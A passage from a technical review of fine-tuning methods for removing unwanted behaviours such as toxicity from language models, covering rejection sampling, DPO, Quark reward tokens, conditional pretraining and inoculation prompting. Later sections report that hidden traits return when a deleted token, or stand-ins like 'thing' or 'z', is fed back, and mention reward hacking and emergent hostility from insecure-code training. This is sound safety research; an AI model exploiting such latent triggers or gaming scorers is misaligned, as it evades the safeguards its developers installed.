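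5. The procedure ends there, or the new model writes the replies for another round.

In the running example, sampling four replies to each of 1,000 prompts gives 4,000, of which about 800 are unwanted. A threshold keeps the other 3,200, while best-of-4 keeps 1,000, one for each prompt. If the base model wrote the replies, those that pass the threshold are samples from p*, so a single round of threshold filtering targets the minimal update.

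The scores can also be used as weights. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) use an objective that multiplies the log-probability of each reply by its reward. Filtering is the case where every reward is 1 or 0. If the replies come from the base model and the weight is exp(r/β), the target distribution is π0(y) · exp(r/β)/Z, which is the optimum π* of the KL-penalised objective. Reward-weighted training and KL-penalised policy gradients can therefore have the same target distribution.

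### The named versions

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest version. It runs for one round and keeps every reply that passes the check. In a current recipe from *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), the base model writes 192 replies to each prompt, a program removes wrong answers and exact duplicates, and the remaining replies become the fine-tuning data.

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, repeats the round many times. In Dong, Xiong and colleagues' *RAFT* (2023), each round takes 2,048 prompts, keeps the best of K replies to each and trains the latest model further on those replies. Their runs used K from 8 to 32 and converged in 10 to 18 rounds. An optional setting ranks replies by r − β · ln(π/π0) instead of the reward r alone. With a yes-or-no reward, this breaks ties in favour of the acceptable reply whose probability has grown least since training began, which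 works against narrowing the model's range of replies.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) reuse each batch of samples several times in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. In a "Grow" step, the model generates a dataset. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the samples that score above a threshold, which rises each time, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer samples pass as the threshold rises, so each step uses a lower learning rate than the last. To keep the model from drifting too far, they also train on the original human-written data, filtered by the same threshold.

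ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, drops the human data and restarts fine-tuning from the base model every round. On a programming task, restarting scored about the same as continuing from the previous round's model on the benchmark used for training, but did substantially better on a second programming benchmark. Restarting only partly keeps the model close to the base, because the replies for the third round still come from the second-round model, and so the training target changes each round. It does discard damage to the weights that the selected replies do not carry forward, such as overfitting to an earlier training file.

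In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) resample after every training step and add a KL term to the supervised loss.

| Method | Replies kept | New samples | Each round starts from | Anchor to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | all that pass | once | base model | only one round |
| RAFT | best of K | every round | latest model | optional KL charge in the ranking |
| ReST | all above a rising threshold | every Grow step | latest model | original data, falling learning rate |
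| ReST-EM | those that pass, at most 10 per prompt | every round | base model | the restart |
| SuperHF | the best of a batch, for example of 16 | every training step | latest model | forward KL in the loss |

Papers use these names inconsistently. For example, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats RAFT and rejection sampling as the same method.

### The drift from choosing the best of n

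Suppose that no two replies have the same score and that each has a very small probability. Give every reply a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's output that scores lower. Ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly over that range. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n · uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the selected distribution to the base distribution. The reverse KL is the average of its logarithm over selected replies:

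KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n under that density. For n = 4 this gives 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats.

In the running example with a yes-or-no reward, the formula greatly overestimates the KL divergence. Best-of-4 selects an unwanted reply only when all four are unwanted, which has probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. When several replies are acceptable they tie, and choosing among them at random leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. The KL divergence is therefore 0.9984 · ln(0.9984/0.8) + 0.0016 · ln(0.0016/0.2) = 0.213 nats, the minimum for that level of removal.

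| n | Unwanted replies among those selected | Standard formula (nats) | True KL with a yes-or-no reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.193 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.636 | 0.213 |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 1.204 | 0.223 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula for the KL divergence is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had used it as an exact value. In their simplest counterexample, two outcomes are equally likely, so the true KL can never exceed ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Their theorem assumes distinct rewards, but it covers ties if all the tied replies count as one outcome. The formula is nearly exact when n is small and every reply has a distinct score and a tiny probability.

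That opposite case is common in practice, because a toxicity classifier returns a graded score and any particular long reply is improbable. Best-of-4 then diverges from the base model by about 0.636 nats. If the unwanted replies are the lowest-scoring fifth, it cuts them to 0.16 per cent, but 0.423 of those nats come only from preferring some acceptable replies to others. Setting a threshold and choosing at random among the replies that pass avoids this extra divergence.

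Beirami and colleagues instead prefer best-of-n. They find that it gives a higher win rate for the same KL than resampling until a reply reaches the threshold. But they count any higher score as a win, even when both replies are harmless. For removing a behaviour, the relevant measure is the share of unwanted replies, and on that measure resampling to the threshold gives p*.

When a share A of replies passes, the threshold procedure has a KL divergence of ln(1/A) nats from the base model, the minimum for full removal. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate this KL without log-probabilities. If the first acceptable reply comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL on average. The sum is 0 when M is 1, 1 when M is 2 and 1.5 when M is 3. Averaging it over many runs on a prompt estimates how much drift full removal requires for that prompt.

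These figures describe the selected replies, so the trained model's drift from the base model has to be measured separately. The model may drift less if training stops early, or much more. With one kept reply per prompt and many passes over the file, it can memorise that reply. Full memorisation is the collapse to a single reply described earlier, where the drift is 4.83 nats in the running example, whatever value the formula gives for the selected replies.

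Repeated rounds are much safer with a fixed threshold than with a rule that always selects the best reply. If training reproduced the selected distribution exactly, a second round of best-of-4 would change the rank probability from u⁴ to u¹⁶, the same as a single round of best-of-16. With distinct scores, the KL divergence from the base model would rise from 0.636 to 1.835 nats. A second round with a fixed threshold would change nothing, since every reply from p* already passes.

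### Filtering as a policy gradient

The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the model's own samples, of r(y) · ∇ln π(y). If acceptable replies get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, only the acceptable replies contribute, and the result is the gradient of their log-likelihood. Likelihood training on the filtered replies gives the same gradient except for scale, because it usually divides by the number of replies kept instead of the number sampled. In the example, this makes the step 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large. Gulcehre and colleagues note the same resemblance for the first updates of ReST.

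The match is exact only while the model being trained is still the one that generated the replies. After several updates, a policy-gradient method either samples again or corrects for the change with the ratio π/π_old, while plain filtering does neither. Xiong and colleagues added the ratio and PPO's clipping to RAFT to make RAFT++. On three mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 52.3 per cent with RAFT to 56.1 with RAFT++, close to GRPO's 56.3. Using the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT, so the correction helped only when clipping limited its size.

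Training on only the highest-scoring samples does not directly lower the probability of failed ones. Suppose that one of eight replies is unwanted. GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, whereas filtering removes it from the training data. Under filtering, its probability falls only because the other seven replies become more likely and probabilities must sum to 1. Acceptable replies that were not sampled in the batch lose probability in the same way.

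Discarding the unwanted replies would not matter with unlimited fresh samples. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same average gradient as rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. Discarding them does matter with finite batches and repeated passes over the same file, especially when the unwanted behaviour is rare. If only 2 per cent of replies are unwanted, fine-tuning on the other 98 per cent is almost the same as training the model on its own unfiltered output. Each acceptable reply should become just 1.02 times as likely, a change that sampling noise can easily hide.

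Training on negative examples can also hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues ran plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, which amounts to fine-tuning on the good replies and training against the bad ones. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 24.2 per cent, compared with 27.6 for RAFT++ and 28.4 for GRPO. In their ablations, most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts where every reply was wrong. They suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a signal to justify making the whole reply less likely. Toxic replies raise a similar problem, since most of their words may be harmless. Filtering is still not a full substitute for GRPO, which did better than even tuned filtering in Chaudhry's October 2026 comparison, covered two sections below.

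### SuperHF and its comparison with PPO

SuperHF minimises

KL(p̃‖π) + β · KL(π0‖π),

where p̃ is the distribution of the selected replies. The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss, apart from a constant. The second is the forward KL from the base model. If each reply counts as a single choice, the optimum is a weighted average, (p̃ + β · π0)/(1 + β).

This average limits how far training can reduce the unwanted behaviour. In the running example, 20 per cent of replies from π0 are unwanted, and best-of-16 selection leaves almost none in p̃. At β = 0.35, a value that Mukobi and colleagues tested, the optimum keeps 0.35/1.35, or about 26 per cent, of the base model's unwanted replies. That leaves 5.2 per cent, and further rounds do not lower it because the second term always pulls towards the same base model. On a prompt where 90 per cent of replies are unwanted, 23 per cent remain. The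 penalty may still be worthwhile for its effect on diversity. In their experiments, training with β = 0 reached the highest reward but produced very similar replies, while β = 0.35 reached a somewhat lower reward and left the similarity of replies almost unchanged.

A 2023 study compared training on the highest-scoring samples with PPO, using LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Training started from three versions of the model: the original, one fine-tuned on replies that people had preferred, and one fine-tuned on about 12,000 instructions with answers. The prompts came in equal parts from five datasets and included attempts to provoke harmful answers. One reward model guided training, and another, trained on different prompts, scored the replies to 1,000 held-out prompts.

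PPO and SuperHF differed most clearly during tuning. In sweeps of 100 runs, 37 per cent of the PPO runs diverged. Reward increased in 15 per cent of the PPO runs, compared with 85.4 per cent of the SuperHF runs. Once Mukobi and colleagues had chosen good settings, both methods were about equally stable over 20 random seeds. SuperHF reached a higher reward than PPO when training started from the instruction-tuned model, and only SuperHF improved the reward when training started from the original LLaMA. However, SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

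On a large multiple-choice test, the squared error between the instruction-tuned model's predicted probabilities and its accuracy was 0.0081. PPO raised this error to 0.0102, and SuperHF lowered it to 0.0050. Neither method changed average scores on general ability and safety benchmarks much. As a judge, GPT-4 ranked the instruction-tuned SuperHF model first of eight overall, although that model lost its direct comparison with the model trained on preferred replies.

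This is weak evidence about today's methods. Mukobi and colleagues spent months adapting an open-source PPO implementation that had not transferred well to their data, so the failure rate partly reflects that software. The two reward models also scored replies very similarly, so the held-out reward is a poor check on reward hacking, where a model gets high scores through the scorer's errors.

Dong and colleagues got broadly similar results with the same base model. From a starting mean reward of 0.77, RAFT reached 2.29 and PPO 2.08, and RAFT's perplexity on held-out human-preferred replies was slightly lower. But RAFT trained all the weights, while memory limits restricted PPO to a small set of added ones. Dong and colleagues also observed that the first rounds of supervised training change the model considerably, and they acknowledge that RAFT may not beat PPO when only a slight modification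 is wanted. This caveat applies to removing one behaviour from an otherwise satisfactory model.

### Ranking in pairs with DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses failed replies without returning to policy gradients. Its data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The loss comes from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. Solving that formula for the reward gives

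r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · ln Z.

The unknown Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The usual model of preferences gives a judge probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) of choosing y⁺, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Putting the trained policy in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss that Xiong and colleagues state:

L = −ln σ(β · ln[π(y⁺)/π0(y⁺)] − β · ln[π(y⁻)/π0(y⁻)]).

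Each update raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻ with the same weight, β · σ(−m), where m is the margin, the quantity inside σ in the loss. At the start m is zero, so σ(−m) is 0.5. Once training has cut the unwanted reply from 20 to 2 per cent, m is 2.51β, and σ(−m) is 0.44 for β = 0.1 but 0.22 for β = 0.5. The updates therefore shrink sooner when β is larger. This shrinkage is DPO's implicit KL constraint, and it requires no sampling from the model and no separate penalty.

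DPO's anchor to the base model depends on disagreement in the preferences. If the rewards differ by 1, judges choose the acceptable reply in 73 per cent of pairs under the preference model. DPO then converges to a policy that lowers the odds of an unwanted reply by a factor of e^(1/β), as in the formula for π*. If a deterministic scorer prefers the acceptable reply every time, no finite margin minimises the loss, so with enough training the unwanted reply's probability approaches zero at any β. The number of training steps then limits drift from the base model more than β does.

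Unlike filtering, DPO has a loss that depends only on the margin between y⁺ and y⁻. Halving the probability of y⁺ and cutting that of y⁻ to a twentieth gives the same loss as leaving y⁺ unchanged and cutting y⁻ to a tenth. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair, which no scorer has checked. Filtering cannot lower its loss by making the kept replies less likely overall. The later section on drift covers how far DPO moves models in practice.

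DPO originally used fixed data from another source, although newer versions resample from the current model between rounds. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments with the Qwen model, iterative DPO averaged 48.8 per cent, below plain RAFT. DPO also needs pairs of acceptable and unwanted replies to the same prompt, which are harder to find when the behaviour is rare. If 20 per cent of replies are unwanted, sampling four replies per prompt yields such a pair for 59 per cent of prompts. If 2 per cent are unwanted, it does so for fewer than 8 per cent.

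### Choosing the settings

The number of samples per prompt, n, should be chosen for the prompts that most often produce unwanted replies. If 90 per cent of replies to a prompt are unwanted, four samples contain no acceptable reply 66 per cent of the time, and 32 samples contain none 3 per cent of the time. When no sample is acceptable, a threshold drops the prompt, while best-of-n without a threshold trains the model on an unwanted reply. Dong and colleagues got higher rewards with more samples per prompt (K), but with diminishing returns: 2.18 for K = 8, 2.25 for 16 and 2.33 for 32.

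Even with a large n, easy prompts dominate the training file. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept replies. Singh and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, then kept at most 10 correct replies per problem. For toxicity, a similar cap would give more weight to the prompts most likely to produce toxic replies. Choosing the kept replies at random leaves the relative frequencies of acceptable replies to each prompt unchanged.

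Removing duplicates changes the relative frequencies of acceptable replies. Suppose the base model gives one acceptable reply 10 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent. A hundred samples contain about ten copies of the first and one of the second, but after deduplication the two count equally. This helps prevent the model from memorising a stock phrase, but it teaches the model a flatter distribution than p*. The effect is greatest for short replies, because long ones rarely repeat exactly.

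Sampling settings can cause drift from the base model even when every reply passes. Singh and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If one token is three times as likely as another under the base model, it is 4.8 times as likely at that temperature, and training on the samples moves the model towards that larger ratio. With K = 8, Dong and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward only from 2.20 to 2.14 and gave more varied output. Temperature 1 with no cut-off therefore suits a minimal update.

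The threshold has to allow for the scorer's errors. If a fifth of the sampled replies are unwanted, and a classifier passes a tenth of those along with every acceptable reply, then 0.02/0.82, or 2.4 per cent, of the kept replies are unwanted. A second round at the same threshold does not help, because a deterministic classifier passes the same bad replies again. A stricter threshold may remove some of them, but it also discards acceptable replies. This lowers A, the fraction of replies kept, and so raises the necessary drift, ln(1/A). Because sampling is separate from training, it is easy to check for unwanted replies by reading a sample of the kept ones before any weights change.

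More rounds help mainly when the first falls short of its target. On mathematics, Singh and colleagues' model reached 41.9 per cent after three rounds, compared with 40.3 per cent after one round with three times as many replies per problem. On programming, which had about a third as many training problems, a second round made the results worse. A run should therefore stop when held-out results stop improving, especially as repeated rounds can reduce diversity.

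Mixing in ordinary data is another way to keep the model close to the base model. Likelihood training on the base model's own replies minimises KL(π0‖π) on the prompts used, so it has the same effect as SuperHF's second term, but only for the prompts the data cover. Replies to unrelated prompts, such as requests for recipes or arithmetic, can help preserve other abilities. Unfiltered replies to the prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour would bring it back. If they made up a quarter of the data for such prompts, the target in the running example would contain 5 per cent unwanted replies.

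Learning rates in these experiments vary widely. Xiong and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ and Dong and colleagues 2 · 10⁻⁵, with two passes over each round's data. Chaudhry trained only small added weight matrices, tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ with two to eight passes, and chose the combination with the best validation accuracy. Validation reward alone is the wrong criterion for a minimal update because it does not measure drift from the base model. A better rule is to set a target rate for the unwanted behaviour on held-out prompts and, among the runs that meet it, choose the one with the lowest KL from the base model.

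## Training on samples labelled with their reward

Conditional training uses every reply, including those that fail, and labels each with its reward level. The prompt later specifies the highest level. Filtering discards the failed replies, and DPO can use them only in pairs.

### From control codes to reward tokens

The labels are based on those in *CTRL* (2019), a language model whose training texts each began with a control code, a short tag for a property such as the text's source. The model learns p(x|c), the probability of a text x given its code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of the text alone. Changing the code therefore changes the kind of text the model produces, without changing its weights.

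*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the code with a number, the total reward the model should obtain. The model plays video games and controls simulated robots by predicting the next action from this number and the past states and actions. On the paper's benchmarks, it matched or beat the leading offline reinforcement-learning methods of the time, although it was trained only to continue recorded sequences.

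Bayes' rule explains why this works. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula, which for a single reply y to a prompt x becomes

π(y | x, R) = π_D(y | x) · P(R | x, y) / P(R | x),

where π_D is the distribution that produced the training data and R is the requested reward. A reply gains probability if it earns R more often than the average reply to that prompt does. If the scorer is deterministic, P(R | x, y) is either 1 or 0, and the formula describes filtering. In the running example, with the labels "good" and "bad", asking for "good" gives p* again.

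Perfect conditional training and perfect filtering therefore have the same target. They can differ only in how a real network learns from limited data. In conditional training, the network still learns about language and the boundary between good and bad from the bad replies, while the labels keep it from imitating those replies when it is conditioned on the label for good ones.

### Quark's loop

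Lu and colleagues added repeated sampling and a KL penalty. Quark runs as follows.

1. The base model writes a reply to every training prompt. The scorer scores each one, and the replies form a pool.
2. A program sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into K equal parts, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, from r₁ for the lowest to r_K for the highest. These are new entries in the vocabulary, each with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network.
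3. For a few hundred steps, training draws replies evenly from all K quantiles, puts the matching token in front of the prompt and raises the log-probability of the reply, minus a penalty for drift.
4. The updated model writes a new reply to every prompt with r_K in front. The scored replies join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

The objective in step 3 is to maximise the average of

ln π(y | x, r_k) − β · Σₜ KL(π0(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, r_k, y_<t)),

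where k is the quantile of the reply, the sum runs over its tokens, and y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The base model never sees the reward token. At each position the program compares the two models' probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, so the penalty is exact and avoids the choice between k1, k2 and k3. It is exact only per token, however. The text before each token comes from the pool and not from fresh samples of the base model, so the sum approximates the forward KL between whole replies.

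The sample code in the appendix to the Quark paper passes the two models to PyTorch's KL function in the order that computes reverse KL, which contradicts the equation. This order is worth checking in any new implementation. The calculations below follow the equation.

Lu and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Toxicity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 base, fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
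| Quantiles, K | 5 | 8 |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Update steps | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Replies per step | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Warm-up steps | 800 | 3,000 |
| Sampling rounds per 8,000 steps | 16 | 8 |

The toxicity experiments used 85,000 prompts and searched over 2 to 10 quantiles, β from 0 to 0.3, and 1 to 16 sampling rounds. Toxicity kept falling as rounds were added, so the best number of rounds may be above 16.

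Quark has fewer fragile settings than PPO. It needs no value network or clipping, and rescaling the reward has no effect because Quark uses only the order of the scores. But this also means that a small difference in score, such as 0.95 against 0.90, can matter as much as a large one if a quantile boundary falls between the two scores.

For the repetition task, Lu and colleagues generated half of the sample pool with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. GPT-2 repeats itself mostly under greedy decoding, so a pool of ordinary samples would contain few examples of the fault. Their method reduced the share of repeated word pairs under greedy decoding from 69 to 40 per cent. Unlikelihood training alone, which directly lowers the probability of tokens that repeat earlier text, reduced it to 24 per cent, and combining the two methods reduced it to 19. A scorer that rates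 only whole replies is poorly suited to a fault that a program can locate token by token.

### How far the labels push the model

Quark's top quantile can be far from the base model. This quantile holds 1/K of the pool, so each reply in it is at most K times as common there as in the pool. If we ignore the KL term and assume that the model learns each quantile perfectly, the model's KL from the pool when conditioned on the top quantile is at most ln K, or 1.61 nats for K = 5. The KL equals ln K when all scores differ and is lower when many replies tie.

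In the running example, removing every unwanted reply causes 0.223 nats of drift. If the score is graded, the other 1.39 nats come from preferring some acceptable replies to others. With a yes-or-no score and ties broken at random, the top fifth would be a random sample of the acceptable replies, so the drift would be 0.223 nats.

The target also moves. At the second sort, half of the pool comes from the base model and half from the first top fifth. Replies in the base model's top fifth are then (1 + 5)/2 = 3 times as common in the pool as in the base model's own output. The top fifth of this pool covers only 0.2/3, or one fifteenth, of the base model's output, and its KL from the base model is ln 15 = 2.71 nats. Carrying on in the same way, with equal numbers of new replies each round, gives these upper figures:

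| Sort | K = 3 (nats) | K = 5 (nats) | K = 9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 2nd | 1.79 | 2.71 | 3.81 |
| 4th | 2.71 | 4.25 | 6.20 |
| 16th | 5.03 | 8.49 | 13.51 |

No real run would reach the bottom row, because the model only partly learns each quantile before the next round begins. The trend still agrees with Lu and colleagues, who found that more quantiles lowered toxicity and slightly worsened the quality of the language.

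The KL term at β = 0.05 reduces the drift only slightly. If each reply is treated as a single choice, the optimum for the top token is a weighted average of the top quantile and the base model, as for SuperHF, with weights of 1/1.05 and 0.05/1.05. At the first sort this lowers the drift from 1.61 to 1.39 nats. It also keeps about 4.8 per cent of the base model's unwanted replies, so 0.95 per cent of all replies in the running example are still unwanted.

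These averages hide differences between prompts, because Quark ranks replies to all prompts in one list. Suppose that 38 per cent of the replies to a harmless prompt reach the top fifth, but only 2 per cent of the replies to a provocative one do. Conditioning on the top token then gives a KL divergence of 0.97 nats on the first prompt and 3.91 on the second. This order is roughly right, because a provocative prompt needs more change, but the amount depends on how its replies rank against replies to other prompts, not on its own rate of unwanted replies.

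For a minimal update, two labels with a fixed threshold seem better than quantiles. Every acceptable reply would be labelled "good", so the target would be p* and would remain p* in later rounds. Lu and colleagues do not report such a variant, so only the calculation supports this choice.

### What the ablations show

Lu and colleagues removed or changed one part of Quark at a time. They measured average maximum toxicity, perplexity under GPT2-XL and the share of distinct three-word sequences on held-out prompts.

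| Who writes the new replies | Quantiles used in training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | all | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Current model, random token | all | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| Base model | all | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Current model, top token | top only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no tokens at all | top only | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

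Sampling with random reward tokens gives almost the same toxicity as sampling from the base model. The calculation above suggests that this is because a model that has learned all five quantiles reproduces the whole pool when it receives random tokens. The new replies then resemble the old ones, so the rewards in the top fifth stay the same, whereas sampling with the top token raises them.

Training on the top quantile alone produced the lowest toxicity but by far the worst text. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the replies in that quantile. This is plausible, but the top token receives every update in this run, compared with a fifth of them when all quantiles are used. If both runs had the same length, this one trained the top token five times as much, which may explain some of the damage. A shorter run would have separated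 the two explanations.

The last row is the closest to reward-ranked training, and it looks bad for that family because both toxicity and perplexity are higher than Quark's. It is also hard to reconcile with the row above it. A token placed before every training example carries no information about reward, so adding one should hardly matter, yet toxicity differs by more than a factor of two between the two rows. The new embedding may act as a learned prompt that speeds up training. Whatever the reason, the last row is weak evidence for preferring labels to filtering.

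The KL penalty made little difference. Toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity 13.3 without it, compared with 0.194 and 12.7 with the exact term. An approximate version, which uses only the log ratio of the sampled token, gave 0.194 and 13.9, worse than no penalty on both measures. Lu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the approximation. They also state that they ran too few random seeds for confidence intervals, so gaps this small may be due to chance. Increasing the penalty's coefficient, β, did lower perplexity and raise toxicity slightly, as expected.

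### Labels from the start of pretraining

If labels let a model learn from bad text without imitating it, they could be used during pretraining instead of to repair a base model afterwards. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it based on the score. To generate text, they started the trained model with the "good" token.

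The labelled model's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining on the same text. The other two tasks were avoiding private information and avoiding badly formatted code. Filtering was the next most dependable method across the three tasks, but on two of them it reduced general ability more than any other method. The labelled model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Programming was the exception, as labelling reduced ability somewhat and filtering did at least as well.

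Korbak and colleagues also trained models without labels at first, adding them only for the last half or the last tenth of training. This was always worse than labelling from the start. For private information, the scores (lower is better) were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is some 330 million tokens, far more than fine-tuning typically uses, so the gap could be wider in a typical fine-tuning run. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their version was not competitive, so the experiment doesn't show whether PPO or conditional training is better.

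Labelling gave only limited protection against prompts chosen to provoke bad output. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for such prompts, and over ten rounds every trained model's score for bad output rose without levelling off, though the labelled model's stayed well below the ordinary model's. The same classifier supplied both the labels and the final scores, which is the circularity described earlier for Perspective.

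*Safety Pretraining* (2025) later used the label to guide generation without requiring a "good" token in the prompt. It inserts a warning token at random places in unsafe text, at a rate of 5 per cent of the text's length, and the model learns to predict the token. During generation, a search procedure steers away from continuations in which the warning becomes likely.

Labelling samples during pretraining cannot repair a model that has already been pretrained, and it provides no base model from which to measure drift. The result still matters here because it suggests that a model that learns a behaviour and then has it removed retains more of it than a model that never learned it as a default.

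### Inoculation prompting

Reward tokens have no meaning until the model is trained on them. Inoculation prompting instead uses a plain instruction as the label, whose meaning the model has already learned. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a sentence asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples that show it, then left the sentence out when testing. Quark, by contrast, adds the best label to the prompt when the model is used.

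The simplest experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model almost never used Spanish on prompts without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals.

In a more serious case, fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws can make a model hostile in unrelated conversations. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples removed most of that hostility, although the model still learned to write the flawed code.

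The instruction's wording matters, since neither a string of symbols nor a sentence of similar form that left out the flaw helped. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad example less surprising, so the training loss exerts less pressure to change the model's general character, and the model learns the trait as something it does when asked. Similarly, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found across four settings that instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training tend to inoculate better against it.

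All this concerns traits that the model does not yet have. In the running example, the base model already gives unwanted replies a fifth of the time without any instruction, and training on more of them paired with an instruction would not lower that rate. An imperfect scorer always leaves some bad examples in the training file, though, and inoculation is still useful for keeping them from making the behaviour worse.

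Harassment is the tested trait closest to toxicity, and inoculation worked poorly on it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three open models of about 30 billion parameters on persuasive but abusive replies. They used the version from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which mixes in clean examples under neutral, unrelated and negated instructions so that the model learns to show the trait only under the exact label. On a scale from 0 to 100, inoculation lowered harassment on ordinary prompts from 24.7 to 18.2 for Qwen and from 22.8 to 19.5 for Gemma, but harassment rose from 8.8 to 20.3 for OLMo.

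### Luck and missing rewards

Bayes' rule also shows when reward conditioning fails. Conditioning raises the probability of replies that often earn the requested reward, regardless of what they earn the rest of the time. Suppose readers rate replies from 1 to 10. A polite reply always gets 7, while a rude joke gets 10 from one reader in ten and 1 from the rest, an average of 1.9. A model asked for a 10 will tell the joke every time, because nothing else ever earns a 10. A policy gradient maximises the average reward, so it would settle on the polite reply.

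*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) covers this failure and a second one, in which the requested reward is absent from the data. Luck hardly affects Quark's toxicity experiment, because the scorer rates a complete reply and always gives the same reply the same score. Luck would matter with human ratings, with a language model as judge, or in a conversation where the score depends on what the user writes next. Averaging several ratings per reply before assigning labels would reduce the problem.

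When no training reply earned the requested reward, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. Quantiles prevent this for the pool as a whole, since a top fifth always exists, but not for individual prompts. The first pool holds one reply per prompt, so four prompts in five have no top-quantile example, and the model has to generalise to them from the rest.

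Lu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 towards positive text, using the same settings as for toxicity. The share of positive continuations rose from 50 to 95 per cent on neutral prompts, but from 0 to only 47 per cent on prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. The latter prompts matter most for removing a behaviour, but the pool has the fewest good examples for them, and an average over all prompts would hide the shortfall.

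### What remains under the low-reward token

Conditional training teaches a model to produce bad replies as well as good ones, so anyone can ask for the bad ones by putting the lowest reward token in front of a prompt. In Quark this danger shrinks somewhat during training, because the reward tokens mark quantiles of a growing pool of replies. In the running example, the unwanted replies at first fill the lowest fifth of the pool. After 16 rounds of clean new replies, the original samples are one seventeenth of the pool, and the unwanted replies make up only about 6 per cent of its lowest fifth. Lu and colleagues observed toxicity falling under every token during training, including the lowest.

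As a direct remedy, they also propose deleting the embeddings of the low-reward tokens before releasing the model, so that those tokens can no longer be fed to the network. They claim only that this should make the behaviour less frequent, because the other weights are unchanged.

Africa and Holmes have since tested something close to this. They created a new token and trained only its embedding, so that the token stood for an unwanted trait. They then used the token as the inoculation label in fine-tuning and deleted it afterwards. When they fine-tuned Qwen on reckless sports advice with an English sentence as the label instead, including that sentence in the prompt made 32 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When the label was the new token, since deleted, the same English sentence produced 0.1 per cent. The trait returned when they put the token back, so deleting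 it had hidden the trait without removing it.

Their controls are less encouraging for Quark. When they skipped the first stage and gave the new token a copy of the embedding for "thing", typing "thing" brought the trait back almost as strongly as the token itself on two of the three models. When they gave it a random embedding, the single letter "z" brought the trait back on Qwen. Quark's tokens fall between these cases, since their embeddings start without meaning and are trained with the rest of the model, so ordinary text may be able to stand in for them too.

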